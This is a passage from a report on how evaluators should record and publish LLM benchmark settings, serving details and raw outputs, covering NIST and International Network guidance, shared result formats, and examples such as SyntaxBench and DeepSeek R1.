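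For a hosted model, the evaluator can't fill in the rows on engine, hardware and batch policy. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, model identifier, date, all request settings and any code the service returns to identify its current set-up. For requests sent through a router such as OpenRouter, they also recommend recording which provider handled each one and whether the router could retry it or switch to another provider. Without this information, a score could mix responses from several hosts, with no way to separate them.

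### Guidance and shared formats

Several organisations published reporting guidance in 2026. On 30 January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results.

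In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, asks evaluators to justify their sampling settings, report reasoning effort, name the provider and keep full logs. Its list of generation settings omits the output cap and stop strings, although either can change a score by more than 80 points.

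Under the guidance, evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected. Readers need this record to judge how much of a score came from choosing the best of many attempts. The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score, with the caveat that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. On a 30-question AIME contest, this split would leave only six to nine questions for the final score, so small benchmarks need a separate source of tuning questions.

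Before a full run, the International Network recommends a small trial to check that results broadly match the developer's published scores. This can reveal a faulty chat template or a badly served model. But if the developer hasn't published its settings, a difference in scores may only mean that the two tests used different settings.

Verma sets out a stricter run record, which a program checks automatically. The check fails if a required field is missing or if the model revision is a label such as "main", which can point to different weights later. He also distinguishes between a record for rerunning the test and a larger bundle for reproducing the exact text. The bundle adds the order of requests, the batches and the state of the cache. His sample record includes the output cap but omits the stop strings and truncation rate, which his checklist requires.

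Shared file formats let researchers compare results from many sources. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such format and a public database that covers more than 22,000 models. Programs convert logs from LM Evaluation Harness, Inspect and HELM (the software behind *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*) into this format. The database keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, evaluators have reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B because they used different harnesses.

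| Source | Generation settings it names | Serving details it names | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Decoding, output cap, stop rules | Engine, precision, hardware, cache, batches | The run fails an automatic check |
| International Network | Sampling settings, reasoning effort | Provider and known serving details | No automatic check |
| Batzner and colleagues | Settings including temperature, number of samples and stop strings | Engine or hosting service | The database accepts the result and marks the gap |
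| Reuel and colleagues | Temperature and output cap | None in the reproducibility check | Readers see a warning that lists the missing fields |

Accepting incomplete results makes sense for a database of past evaluations, since a strict rule would exclude nearly all of them. For a new run, Verma's approach is better because the evaluator can still find the missing information. Reuel and colleagues' check helps spot the worst gaps, but a result can pass with only a temperature and an output limit, which is far from enough to repeat the test.

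NIST has also published advice on error bars in its report AI 800-3, which uses a type of statistical model that can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST applied this approach to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. This analysis needs the score for every question, not just the average.

### Published reports against the list

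Developers' own results had the largest reporting gaps in Reuel and colleagues' database. The database held results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside evaluators' entries filled 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the developers' entries filled none.

DeepSeek's R1 report gives the temperature, top-p and number of responses, which is enough for another laboratory to try to reproduce the average score. Reproducing the exact text would also require the seeds, engine version and batch policy.

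*SyntaxBench*, the October 2026 test of simple text operations, gives more detail than most. Besides the decoding and stopping settings, Larni and colleagues report the share of responses from which they could extract an answer. They also name the engine and number format for several models, which shows that these varied.

| Model | Engine | Number format | Overall score | Responses without a valid answer |
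|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Ollama | MXFP4 (4-bit) | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | vLLM | BF16 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM | FP8 (8-bit) | 69.0% | 0% |

These scores are for thinking mode with four worked examples. The engine is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS's lead, which comes largely from one task, counting the edits that turn one string into another. GPT-OSS scored 89.0% on it, and no other model scored above 43.0%. Gemma's 2.2-point lead over Qwen is much less certain, since the models ran in different number formats. Readers can tell these two cases apart only because the paper names the engines and formats.

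GPT-OSS gave no valid answer in 3.6% of its responses, but that figure doesn't show how many of them reached the output cap and how many had formatting errors. Finish reasons would distinguish the two. Larni and colleagues say they will release their code soon, but until they do, another laboratory can't check the extraction rules.

### The burden of reporting and the case for raw outputs

Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand, partly because it repeats work they have already done for other reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes a short minimum that includes the method, model settings and uncertainty, and says that expectations should be proportionate.

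Evaluators don't need to write most of the run record by hand, because the harness and engine already contain the information. Verma points out that recording a setting adds almost no overhead, while restricting how the evaluation runs, such as by fixing the batches, can slow it. A laboratory can therefore record its batch policy without the slowdown that a deterministic mode can cause.

Releasing the raw outputs may be a simpler solution. The invented GSM8K run produced about 9 million tokens, or roughly 36 megabytes of plain text, which is easy to share. Other researchers could use the outputs to count unfinished responses, try a different answer extractor and calculate the score at lower output limits. Inspect can already rescore a saved log without running the model again. Pape and colleagues also recommend publishing the mark for each question, so that others can compare two models item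 by item.

Raw outputs alone don't show how to produce more of them. Text generated at a temperature of 0.1 can look the same as text from greedy decoding, and the response doesn't include the top-p, the seed or the full prompt. Saved text also lacks anything that a cap or stop string cut off, as Hugging Face found with the decimal answers on DROP. A settings record is therefore better for repeating the test, although raw outputs are better for checking a published score.

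Some outputs should also stay private. Publishing responses to a secret benchmark can reveal its questions and answers, which may then enter the training data of later models. Responses to harmful requests may themselves be dangerous. In these cases an evaluator can still publish the settings, truncation rate and error bars, and let an outside auditor inspect the text. Publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, would let another laboratory confirm an exact match, but it wouldn't show where two responses began to differ.

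The International Network does not say which items an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. If the goal is to reproduce an average score, the priorities are the model revision, full prompt, decoding settings, output cap, stopping rules and scoring code, because an error in any of these can shift the average. The number of responses and the truncation rate are easy to add. The engine and its version come next, and become essential when two models' scores are close. The order of requests and the contents of each batch matter mainly to a laboratory that needs to reproduce the same text.
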